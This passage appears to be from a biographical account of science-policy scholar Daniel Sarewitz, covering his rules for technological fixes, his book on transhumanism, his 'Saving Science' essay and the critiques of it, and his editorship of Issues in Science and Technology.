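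He took a more practical approach in "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", which he and the economist Richard Nelson published in *Nature* in December 2008. A technological fix gets round a social problem without first persuading people to behave differently. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had popularised the phrase in 1966. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted to know why such fixes work for some problems and not for others, and they proposed three conditions:

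1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standard technology that already exists.

Vaccination meets all of them. As ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains, a vaccine handles almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its benefits are clear enough for parents, doctors, insurers and schools to cooperate. Researchers have also been improving the same basic technology for more than two centuries, and it began with folk wisdom and trial and error rather than basic research.

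Teaching children to read meets none of these conditions. No device solves the problem by itself, so new knowledge has to pass through teachers, training and school organisation. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that no method had stayed dominant for long, and that there was no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century.

Sarewitz and Nelson were too gloomy about the evidence on teaching reading. In 2000 a US government panel had found that systematic phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds, improves children's reading. Mississippi adopted this approach in the 2010s, and the reading scores of its nine- and ten-year-olds rose from near the bottom of the national rankings to above average. But the state also retrained teachers, sent coaches to weak schools and made children repeat a year if they failed a reading test. They had said that progress without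 an effective technology would take this kind of effort.

Their advice on climate change has held up less well. According to Hill, they concluded in *Three rules for technological fixes* that research should concentrate on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, not on low-carbon energy. Air capture fits the first two rules well, because it removes the gas that causes the problem and engineers can measure how much it removes. But solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while air-capture plants still remove a tiny fraction of the world's emissions. The rules leave out cost and the advantage of a product that people will buy for reasons unrelated to the climate.

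The Covid-19 vaccines were a harder test of the case that had inspired the rules. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke pointed out that the vaccines came quickly partly because researchers had been working on the underlying technology for decades. Sarewitz warned against drawing general lessons from vaccines, calling them "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). The benefit of a mask, by contrast, depends on its material, how people wear it and how close together they stand, so experts and politicians can keep arguing about it.

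He also wrote that this technology "even trumps politics", but within months vaccination rates in Republican and Democratic parts of the country had drifted apart. By August 2021, Axios was warning in *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) that distrust could undermine even the best vaccines. Pielke had noticed one reason, which is that people who have never seen anyone with polio have less cause to value the vaccine. The benefits must be clear to the people who have to accept the technology as well as to researchers.

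### *The Techno-Human Condition*

Sarewitz's next book was about technologies whose effects are much harder to judge. It came out of an Arizona State project on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The project began in 2006 with money from the Metanexus Institute, which promotes dialogue between science and religion. In 2007 Sarewitz and Braden Allenby, an engineer and ethicist at the university, became research fellows for a study called "Transhumanism, Nature, and Technology: Reinventing the Enlightenment". In April 2008 Sarewitz gave a public lecture titled "Can Technology Make You Better?"

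MIT Press published Sarewitz and Braden Allenby's book, *The Techno-Human Condition*, in 2011. According to the Czech reviewer Eva Žáčková, they had planned to analyse the environmental effects of transhumanism, but ended up using the subject mainly to examine how people and technology are related. They thought people had always changed themselves with technology, so there was no untouched human nature to defend or leave behind.

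They distinguish three ways of seeing a technology, which the railway illustrates. At Level I, a train is a tool that takes a passenger from one town to another. At Level II, it belongs to a social and technical system of track, companies, safety rules and habits, and its usefulness depends on all of them. At Level III, railways are part of a planet-wide system that nobody controls. Railways led to standard time because companies could not run fast trains on hundreds of local clocks. They also let Prussia gather armies quickly enough to defeat its neighbours, and they transformed the landscape of the American Midwest. A passenger can easily check whether a train arrives on time, but the people who built the first railways could not have predicted these wider effects.

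Allenby and Sarewitz think the debate over human enhancement mixes up these levels. A clinical trial can answer the Level I question of whether a concentration pill helps a student work for an evening. Enthusiasts claim that a population of sharper people would be wiser and happier, while opponents predict a more unequal or less human society. These are claims about Level III, but both sides argue as if the answer followed from what the pill does for one person.

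In Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), Allenby argues that someone who refuses an enhancement can still compete if a quarter of the population takes it, but becomes "the new subnormal" if three-quarters do, even though neither the person nor the enhancement has changed. He concludes that it is a mistake to treat an imagined utopia or nightmare as real and base present policy on it. He also doubts that bans would work, because rival countries might go ahead anyway. He and Sarewitz recommend using scenarios to practise for surprises, much as armies use war games.

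This goes too far if it means that nobody can foresee any large effect. Allenby remarks that Gottlieb Daimler could not have had global climate change in mind when he looked at his new engine in 1885. But eleven years later the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide increased. He got the physics roughly right but expected the change to take many centuries, because he did not foresee how fast industry would grow. Governments have also controlled some technologies with planetary effects, including the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

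Allenby's article was part of a debate with the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, and Kyle Munkittrick of the IEET, an institute sympathetic to transhumanism. Munkittrick asked whether people want to be transhuman, and answered, "Yes, absolutely". Allenby replied that letting people choose for themselves was the easy answer and ignored how one person's choice affects everyone else.

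A reviewer in Times Higher Education found the examples interesting but the lessons "rather banal", since most of them amounted to respecting human ignorance. The reviewer compared the argument to that of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that planners can never know enough to run an economy, and complained that the authors never said whether they wanted a transhuman future. The complaint has some force, because a legislator deciding whether to approve the pill learns which questions a trial can answer but gets little help with the others.

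The same reviewer was harsher about the authors' colleagues, who were using focus groups and science cafés to collect reactions to imagined enhancements. The reviewer called this "basically market research" to prepare the public for such products, and the book did not mention it. The 2002 paper on real-time assessment gives the charge some support, because Guston and Sarewitz wanted to identify public concerns that could become "showstoppers" before a technology was developed. Marketers would want to know about such concerns too, but Guston and Sarewitz also hoped that scientists would change their research in response, which is seldom a goal of market research.

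Jende Andrew Huang, who described himself as sympathetic to transhumanism, replied in a review of *The Techno-Human Condition* for *The Humanist*. He objected that transhumanists already knew enhancement would have unforeseen consequences and were already having the conversations that Allenby and Sarewitz called for. He also accused them of relying on *The Religion of Technology*, a book that he attributed to David Noebel, a Christian conservative campaigner, but that the historian David F. Noble wrote.

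Huang's main point is sound. Nick Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, published a paper in 2002 on how new technologies might destroy humanity. But Huang also accepts that transhumanists have taken a side, and Allenby and Sarewitz complained that nobody knows enough to do so.

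## Columnist, editor and critic of research

While running CSPO, Sarewitz also began writing for scientists who had never read a book on science policy. He became a regular columnist for *Nature* in 2009, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, a magazine he later joined, and he still held that role at *Nature* in 2016.

### The *Nature* column

In "Beware the creeping cracks of bias" (May 2012), Sarewitz argued that more money would not fix bias in research. He thought the errors in biomedical research mostly favoured positive results, because universities and journals reward such results, and so would not cancel out over many studies as random errors should. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen had recently tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and had confirmed only six. Sarewitz thought the trouble had shown up first in medicine because doctors try to use the findings,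 and patients do not get better when the findings are biased.

"Sometimes science must give way to religion" appeared that August, a few weeks after physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why other particles have mass. Sarewitz, a self-described atheist, wrote that most people cannot follow the mathematics behind the Higgs and so have to take it on faith, and that visiting the temples of Angkor in Cambodia had given him a stronger sense of the mystery of existence. The comparison is loose, because two separate teams had found the particle and other physicists could check their work, which gives non-physicists a good reason to trust them.

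In "Science must be seen to bridge the political divide" (January 2013), Sarewitz warned that Republicans would come to see science as a Democratic interest group. Sixty-eight Nobel laureates had endorsed Barack Obama for re-election, and of the 43 whose political donations were on record, only five had ever given to a Republican. Sarewitz suggested that expert panels on divisive issues include scientists of different political views and say so publicly. This would be hard to arrange, because only 6 per cent of American scientists called themselves Republicans in a 2009 Pew survey. It would also encourage officials to ask about scientists' politics before appointing them.

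### Editing *Issues in Science and Technology*

In the autumn of 2013, Arizona State joined the National Academies and the University of Texas at Dallas as a publisher of *Issues in Science and Technology*, and Sarewitz became the magazine's editor. Kevin Finneran, who had been editor-in-chief since 1991, stayed in that post. Sarewitz, a critic of the scientific establishment, was now editing a magazine that the National Academies helped fund. The Academies advise the government and elect the country's most eminent scientists as members.

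Sarewitz took over as editor-in-chief in August 2019, after what he called "six years of apprenticeship". Finneran, in his farewell, *Keep on Truckin'* (2019), described Sarewitz as a "slayer of tired assumptions and lazy argument".

In *No End in Sight* (2019), Sarewitz explained what he wanted the magazine to do. He went back to its first issue, from 1984, in which Daniel Yankelovich, president of the organisation Public Agenda, described a gap between the successes of science and the failure to solve human problems. Sarewitz thought the gap had persisted, although he wrote that the problems of AIDS and the ozone layer had since been addressed "with remarkable success". He had earlier used both problems to show the limits of research.

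He wanted readers to learn how facts combine with political and social outlooks to produce competing views of the world, and he looked forward to letters from people who disagreed. The same issue included an article on the dangers of "climate emergency" politics to democracy, another in favour of keeping the weedkiller Roundup on the market, and a plan for cutting carbon emissions in parts of the economy that climate policy usually neglects.

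He used his editorials to continue the argument with Vannevar Bush. In May 2020 the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to spend $100 billion on technology, reached the Senate. Ten days later, the University of Colorado closed the science policy centre that Roger Pielke Jr. had founded. Sarewitz concluded in Issues in Science and Technology that nobody cares about science policy analysis unless it gives reasons for a bigger research budget.

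The bill would have paid for work in ten fields, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing and robotics, and for new technology centres in regions that had lost their industries. Sarewitz approved of helping those regions but thought the plan would fail because it copied DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In his view, DARPA succeeds because the armed forces know what they need and can test and use the results, while the National Science Foundation has no such customer. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2022 but then provided far less money than it had authorised, so his prediction has not had a fair test.

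### "Saving Science"

Sarewitz made his fullest attack on the postwar bargain in *Saving Science*, an essay of nearly 14,000 words published in The New Atlantis in 2016. It begins with Vannevar Bush's claim that science advances through "the free play of free intellects", when researchers choose their own questions. Sarewitz called this a "bald-faced but beautiful lie", though he thought Bush was exploiting a popular belief more than trying to deceive.

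The belief had brought in a great deal of money. Federal spending on basic research rose from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012, a twentyfold increase after inflation. At universities and colleges it rose from $82 million to $24 billion, more than fortyfold, again after inflation, while federal support for applied research there reached just under $10 billion. Scientists had less freedom than these figures suggest, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose mission is to improve health, pays for about half of all federal basic research, and much of that work concerns particular diseases.

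Sarewitz drew three lessons from the history of research since the Second World War. The first is that science advances fastest, and benefits society most, when it is steered towards solving problems, especially technological ones. The second is that without such steering it tends to go wrong in ways that damage science itself. The third is that closer contact with the rest of society, if carefully arranged, will make research more reliable.

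His evidence for the first lesson was the Department of Defense. During the Cold War it brought together universities, companies and the military users of new technology, and it kept paying for inventions that no ordinary customer would have bought. The first digital computer cost about $500,000 and had no immediate commercial use. When computer science lagged behind the military's needs, the department's research agency created the discipline by funding work at a few universities. Army money and military orders kept transistor makers in business in the early 1950s. Boeing used a similar design for its 707 airliner and the refuelling aircraft it was developing for the Air Force. By Sarewitz's count, eleven of the thirteen technologies essential to the iPhone go back to military investment.

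This is strong evidence that directed research can produce great inventions, but direction may not have been the main cause, because the department also had almost unlimited money and a rival to beat. Sarewitz noted that the Pentagon had since become less creative, and he blamed bureaucracy, interference from Congress and expensive projects such as the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon still had a mission and was still its own customer, so those two advantages were not enough to keep it creative.

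### The Army's breast cancer programme

Sarewitz's main example from outside defence is breast cancer research, though this too was a military programme. Fran Visco, a trial lawyer in Philadelphia, learned in 1987 that she had breast cancer and became the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition. In February 1992 the coalition brought together researchers it considered innovative, who agreed that the field could use $300 million in new money well. Because of how Congress had drawn up its budget, most of this had to go through the Department of Defense. In November, Congress gave the Army $210 million.

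At first the Army planned to pass most of the money to the National Cancer Institute. But the institute's director told the activists that research was hard to redirect because scientists' own interests set the priorities. The Army's head of research, Major General Richard Travis, promised them "a seat at the table". Patients helped plan the programme and choose projects, and eventually joined the panels that judged the scientific merit of proposals.

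In its first round of grants, in 1993–94, the programme supported Dennis Slamon's work on Herceptin, a drug that attacks a specific target on tumour cells. NIH reviewers had turned the project down several times. Herceptin was one of the most important advances in breast cancer treatment in recent decades. Slamon gave the patients full credit for the programme's openness to unpopular ideas, and admitted he had doubted whether lay people could review science.

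Herceptin is weaker evidence for steering research than Sarewitz suggests. Doctors began testing it in patients in 1992, before the Army awarded any grants. The drug is a monoclonal antibody, a copy of a single immune protein, and immunologists invented the technique for making these in the 1970s while studying how the body produces antibodies. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, included monoclonal antibodies among the curiosity-driven breakthroughs he accused Sarewitz of overlooking. The case is good evidence that patients can improve the choice of projects, but they could choose this one only because other scientists had already followed their curiosity.

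After twenty years and $2 billion, Visco herself was disappointed. "At some point," she told Sarewitz, "you really have to save a life." She saw researchers rush from one fashionable topic to the next and build careers "around one gene or one protein", while about 40,000 American women a year still died of the disease.

Sarewitz's explanation was that the Army could fund unusual projects but could not coordinate everyone else developing treatments, the way the Pentagon had coordinated weapons development. That is plausible, but it implies that the Cold War model is very hard to copy, because few civilian problems have a single customer who can pay for everything and direct everyone else.

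The coalition then tried to manage the science itself. It recruited about thirty scientists to develop a preventive vaccine and set 2020 as the deadline for ending breast cancer. An editorial in *Nature* objected that discoveries cannot be made on a schedule. Sarewitz admired the deadline as a way of holding scientists to account. The deadline was missed, and breast cancer still kills more than 40,000 American women a year.

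### Are the failures typical?

The second lesson, that research without steering goes wrong, depends on a long list of unreliable results. Besides the Amgen figures, Sarewitz cited a project in which psychologists repeated one hundred experiments and reproduced 39 per cent of the results. More than a thousand breast cancer studies had used a cell line that turned out to be skin cancer. Other researchers had retested over a hundred drugs in mice with a form of motor neurone disease and could not reproduce any of the reported benefits.

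Susan Fitzpatrick, a neuroscientist who ran a foundation that funds brain research, told him how this can happen. Mice do not develop Alzheimer's disease, even in old age, so researchers breed mice with one feature of the disease, such as protein deposits in the brain, and look for drugs that remove it. This steadily produces data to publish, but the deposits have a different cause from the human disease. Of 244 Alzheimer's compounds that reached human trials between 2002 and 2012, US regulators approved one, and it did not work very well.

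Sarewitz argued that technology "keeps science honest". If physicists misunderstand semiconductors, the transistor will not work. In fields where no device depends on a result, only other scientists judge it, and they compete for the same grants and have the same reasons to publish striking results.

Readers disagreed about the essay. Judith Curry, a climate scientist known for criticizing mainstream climate research, called it "a tour de force" in *Dan Sarewitz on Saving Science* (2016). *Response to New Atlantis piece about "Saving Science (from itself)"* (2016), on a biology laboratory's blog, describes it as "long, rambling".

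The New Atlantis published a set of letters in 2017 under the title *Must Science Be Useful?* In one, Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard said that young fields always make mistakes, as when astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe and chemists believed burning released a substance called phlogiston. They argued that cancer and nutrition are at least as complicated, so similar errors should be expected. Sarewitz replied that the problem was closer to old age than to youth. He pointed to overpublication, brutal competition and large numbers of scientists in insecure jobs, which he said also affected mature fields such as theoretical physics.

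Neither side could prove its case with the evidence in the essay. Amgen had not picked its 53 studies at random, and nearly all the other examples came from medicine and psychology. Sarewitz acknowledged this but thought many other fields were probably "as bad or worse", and offered little evidence beyond a survey of statistical practice in economics. He also wrote of decline, but nobody had run similar tests on research from the 1950s, so there was nothing to compare the new figures with.

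One of Sarewitz's most alarming figures was wrong. He reported that up to 70 per cent of the positive findings in about 40,000 brain-imaging studies could be false. The researchers he relied on had measured how often certain software could find an effect where none existed, not the share of positive findings that were false. They soon corrected their statement about the 40,000 studies, and one of them estimated that the worst problem affected about 3,500.

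Some scientists doubted that there was a crisis. In *Publication Blues* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), a former head of biology at Columbia University replied to another critic of research that the crisis, "if there is one", was a lack of money for training and research.

A harder problem for Sarewitz is that much of the research with the worst record was already aimed at a technology, namely drugs. Sarewitz (2017), in *Saving science. A reply*, pointed out that failed drug trials had helped to reveal how poor the underlying science was. But those trials came years after the first papers, and the practical goal did not keep the scientists honest in the meantime.

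### Questions that science cannot answer

Many questions will never have a decisive test. In 1972 Alvin Weinberg gave the name "trans-science" to questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. His example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Measuring it directly would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years, so engineers have to calculate it from assumptions on which experts can reasonably disagree.

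Sarewitz used Weinberg's idea to extend his earlier argument about an excess of objectivity. Physicists can rely on every hydrogen atom being the same, but classrooms, tumours and economies differ from each other and change over time. Some researchers test whether genetically modified crops yield more by running field trials with controlled soil and water, while others survey real farms, where conditions vary. The two methods often give contradictory answers, and the data cannot show which is the better guide to the future.

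Sarewitz expected "big data" to make false findings more common. Researchers have linked more than a hundred variables to obesity, from genes to how fast people eat. Even a few of these can be combined in billions of ways, so a search through a large data set will turn up many connections that exist only by chance. The danger is real, but researchers can guard against much of it by testing promising connections on data they have not yet used.

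Technology cannot settle trans-scientific questions. Sarewitz instead proposed making researchers accountable to people with a specific problem. For example, Jeff Marqusee, who ran environmental research for the Department of Defense, asked how the dry soil of military bases and the diet of soldiers affected their exposure to lead, rather than how toxic lead is in general. This produced answers the Army could use. The approach would help less with questions such as whether to build nuclear power stations, where the people affected want different things.

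### Who should steer, and how much

Marqusee also stopped projects that were scientifically productive but did not help his department. One researcher was measuring dozens of signs of stress in a protected species. Marqusee ended the project because he decided the results would never show a base manager why the animals were declining. He admitted that something useful might have come of it.

The writer Kenneth Silber sent The New Atlantis an example of what can be lost through such decisions. In the 1960s a Canadian expedition collected soil on Easter Island to find out why the islanders did not get tetanus. A drug company later searched the samples for natural antimicrobials and found rapamycin, which also suppressed the immune system and had no clear medical use. When the company closed the laboratory in 1983, the compound was due to be destroyed, but its discoverer, Suren Sehgal, kept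 some in his freezer. Doctors now use it to prevent rejection of transplanted organs. Sarewitz's published reply did not discuss the case.

He did answer other examples from Michael Merrifield, who had pointed out that the World Wide Web came from a particle physics laboratory and that Wi-Fi used methods developed by radio astronomers. Sarewitz replied that the physicists had built the Web to solve the practical problem of sharing information, and that radio astronomy itself had begun with research at Bell Labs on noise in overseas telephone calls. Both accounts are accurate. Anyone who traces an invention back far enough will find both curiosity and practical need, so such examples cannot settle how much a government should spend on research driven by each.

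The biologist Mariano Bizzarri and three colleagues accused Sarewitz of wanting to run science like the Manhattan Project. They cited the malaria drug artemisinin, which the Chinese scientist Youyou Tu developed from a traditional remedy, outside Western drug companies. Sarewitz answered that the case supported him, because China had organised the search after North Vietnam asked for help with malaria among its soldiers. He said he was calling for institutions that bring creative scientists and practical problems together, not for control. The journal's editors replied that Einstein had no application in mind when he developed general relativity, and that its later use in satellite navigation did not make it a greater achievement.

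Stephen Curry complained that Sarewitz never explained how to manage science, beyond a couple of military examples. Sarewitz also had a civilian example, A. J. Kumar, a doctoral student at Harvard. Kumar asked doctors who had worked in Africa what they needed, then developed a test for sickle-cell disease that takes fifteen minutes and costs less than a dollar. But nobody had managed Kumar; he chose the problem himself, which is close to what Vannevar Bush recommended.

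Under pressure from the letters, Sarewitz clarified and softened his position. He wrote that governments should support the pure pursuit of knowledge and protect it from demands for relevance. Following Weinberg, he suggested treating it as an overhead, a fixed fraction of all spending on research and technology. He did not propose a figure because he considered that a political decision. After he accepted the case for supporting pure research, he and most of his critics were arguing about how large the fraction should be.

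### The pandemic

On 24 March 2020, as governments were closing schools and businesses, Slate published Sarewitz's *What the Pandemic Is Telling Us About Science, Politics, and Values*. His magazine published it the next day as *Pandemic Science and Politics*. He thought Covid-19 might be an exception to everything he had written about science and politics.

Sarewitz argued that nearly everyone shared the goal of preventing deaths. The cause was plain, and people could see hospitals filling up. Forecasters could check their models against new figures every day, whereas nobody can wait centuries to check a model of buried nuclear waste. Politicians could therefore act on uncertain facts without hiding the uncertainty. Bill de Blasio, the Democratic mayor of New York, and Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, followed much the same policy. Sarewitz admitted that the parties were fighting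 over economic aid, but he thought the disease itself left little room for ideology.

He had changed his mind by the summer. In his editorial on the Endless Frontier Act, he wrote that there was enough truth about Covid-19 "for pretty much everyone to have a version on their side". He challenged readers who blamed the disputes on ignorant politicians to look at the research on cloth masks and the drug hydroxychloroquine. A year after the essay appeared, Origins, a history magazine from Ohio State University, quoted him calling it "the dumbest thing I ever wrote".

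The essay's general theory held up better than its forecast. Sarewitz had said that people act together on uncertain science when they share values, but he was wrong to think that they shared them in this case. Almost everyone wanted fewer deaths, but they disagreed about how much schooling, income and freedom to give up for it, and fighting the disease could not be separated from its effect on the economy. The split he had warned about in *Nature* became much wider. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14 per cent in April 2020 to 38 per cent in 2023.

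### Retirement and after

Sarewitz retired in about 2021. CSPO's *He Told Us There'd Be Days Like These* places his retirement almost 25 years after his 1997 article on social change and science policy. It quotes the article's warning about information technology and calls him "frequently, presciently, terribly, right". In his last editorial before he left, he described three competing plans for American research but did not predict which would win. The plans were to support the institutions that had succeeded in the past, to solve present problems, or to prepare for the unknown.

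Lisa Margonelli succeeded Sarewitz and is listed as editor-in-chief on the *About Us* page of Issues in Science and Technology. He published another essay in The New Atlantis in spring 2022.

The magazine has continued to discuss his questions. In an editorial on how the public could help choose research, Margonelli (2025) returned to the breast cancer activists who had turned to the Department of Defense. Sarewitz had presented them as a model, but Margonelli saw them as a sign that scientists had mostly refused to share power, so that only the loudest members of the public were heard.
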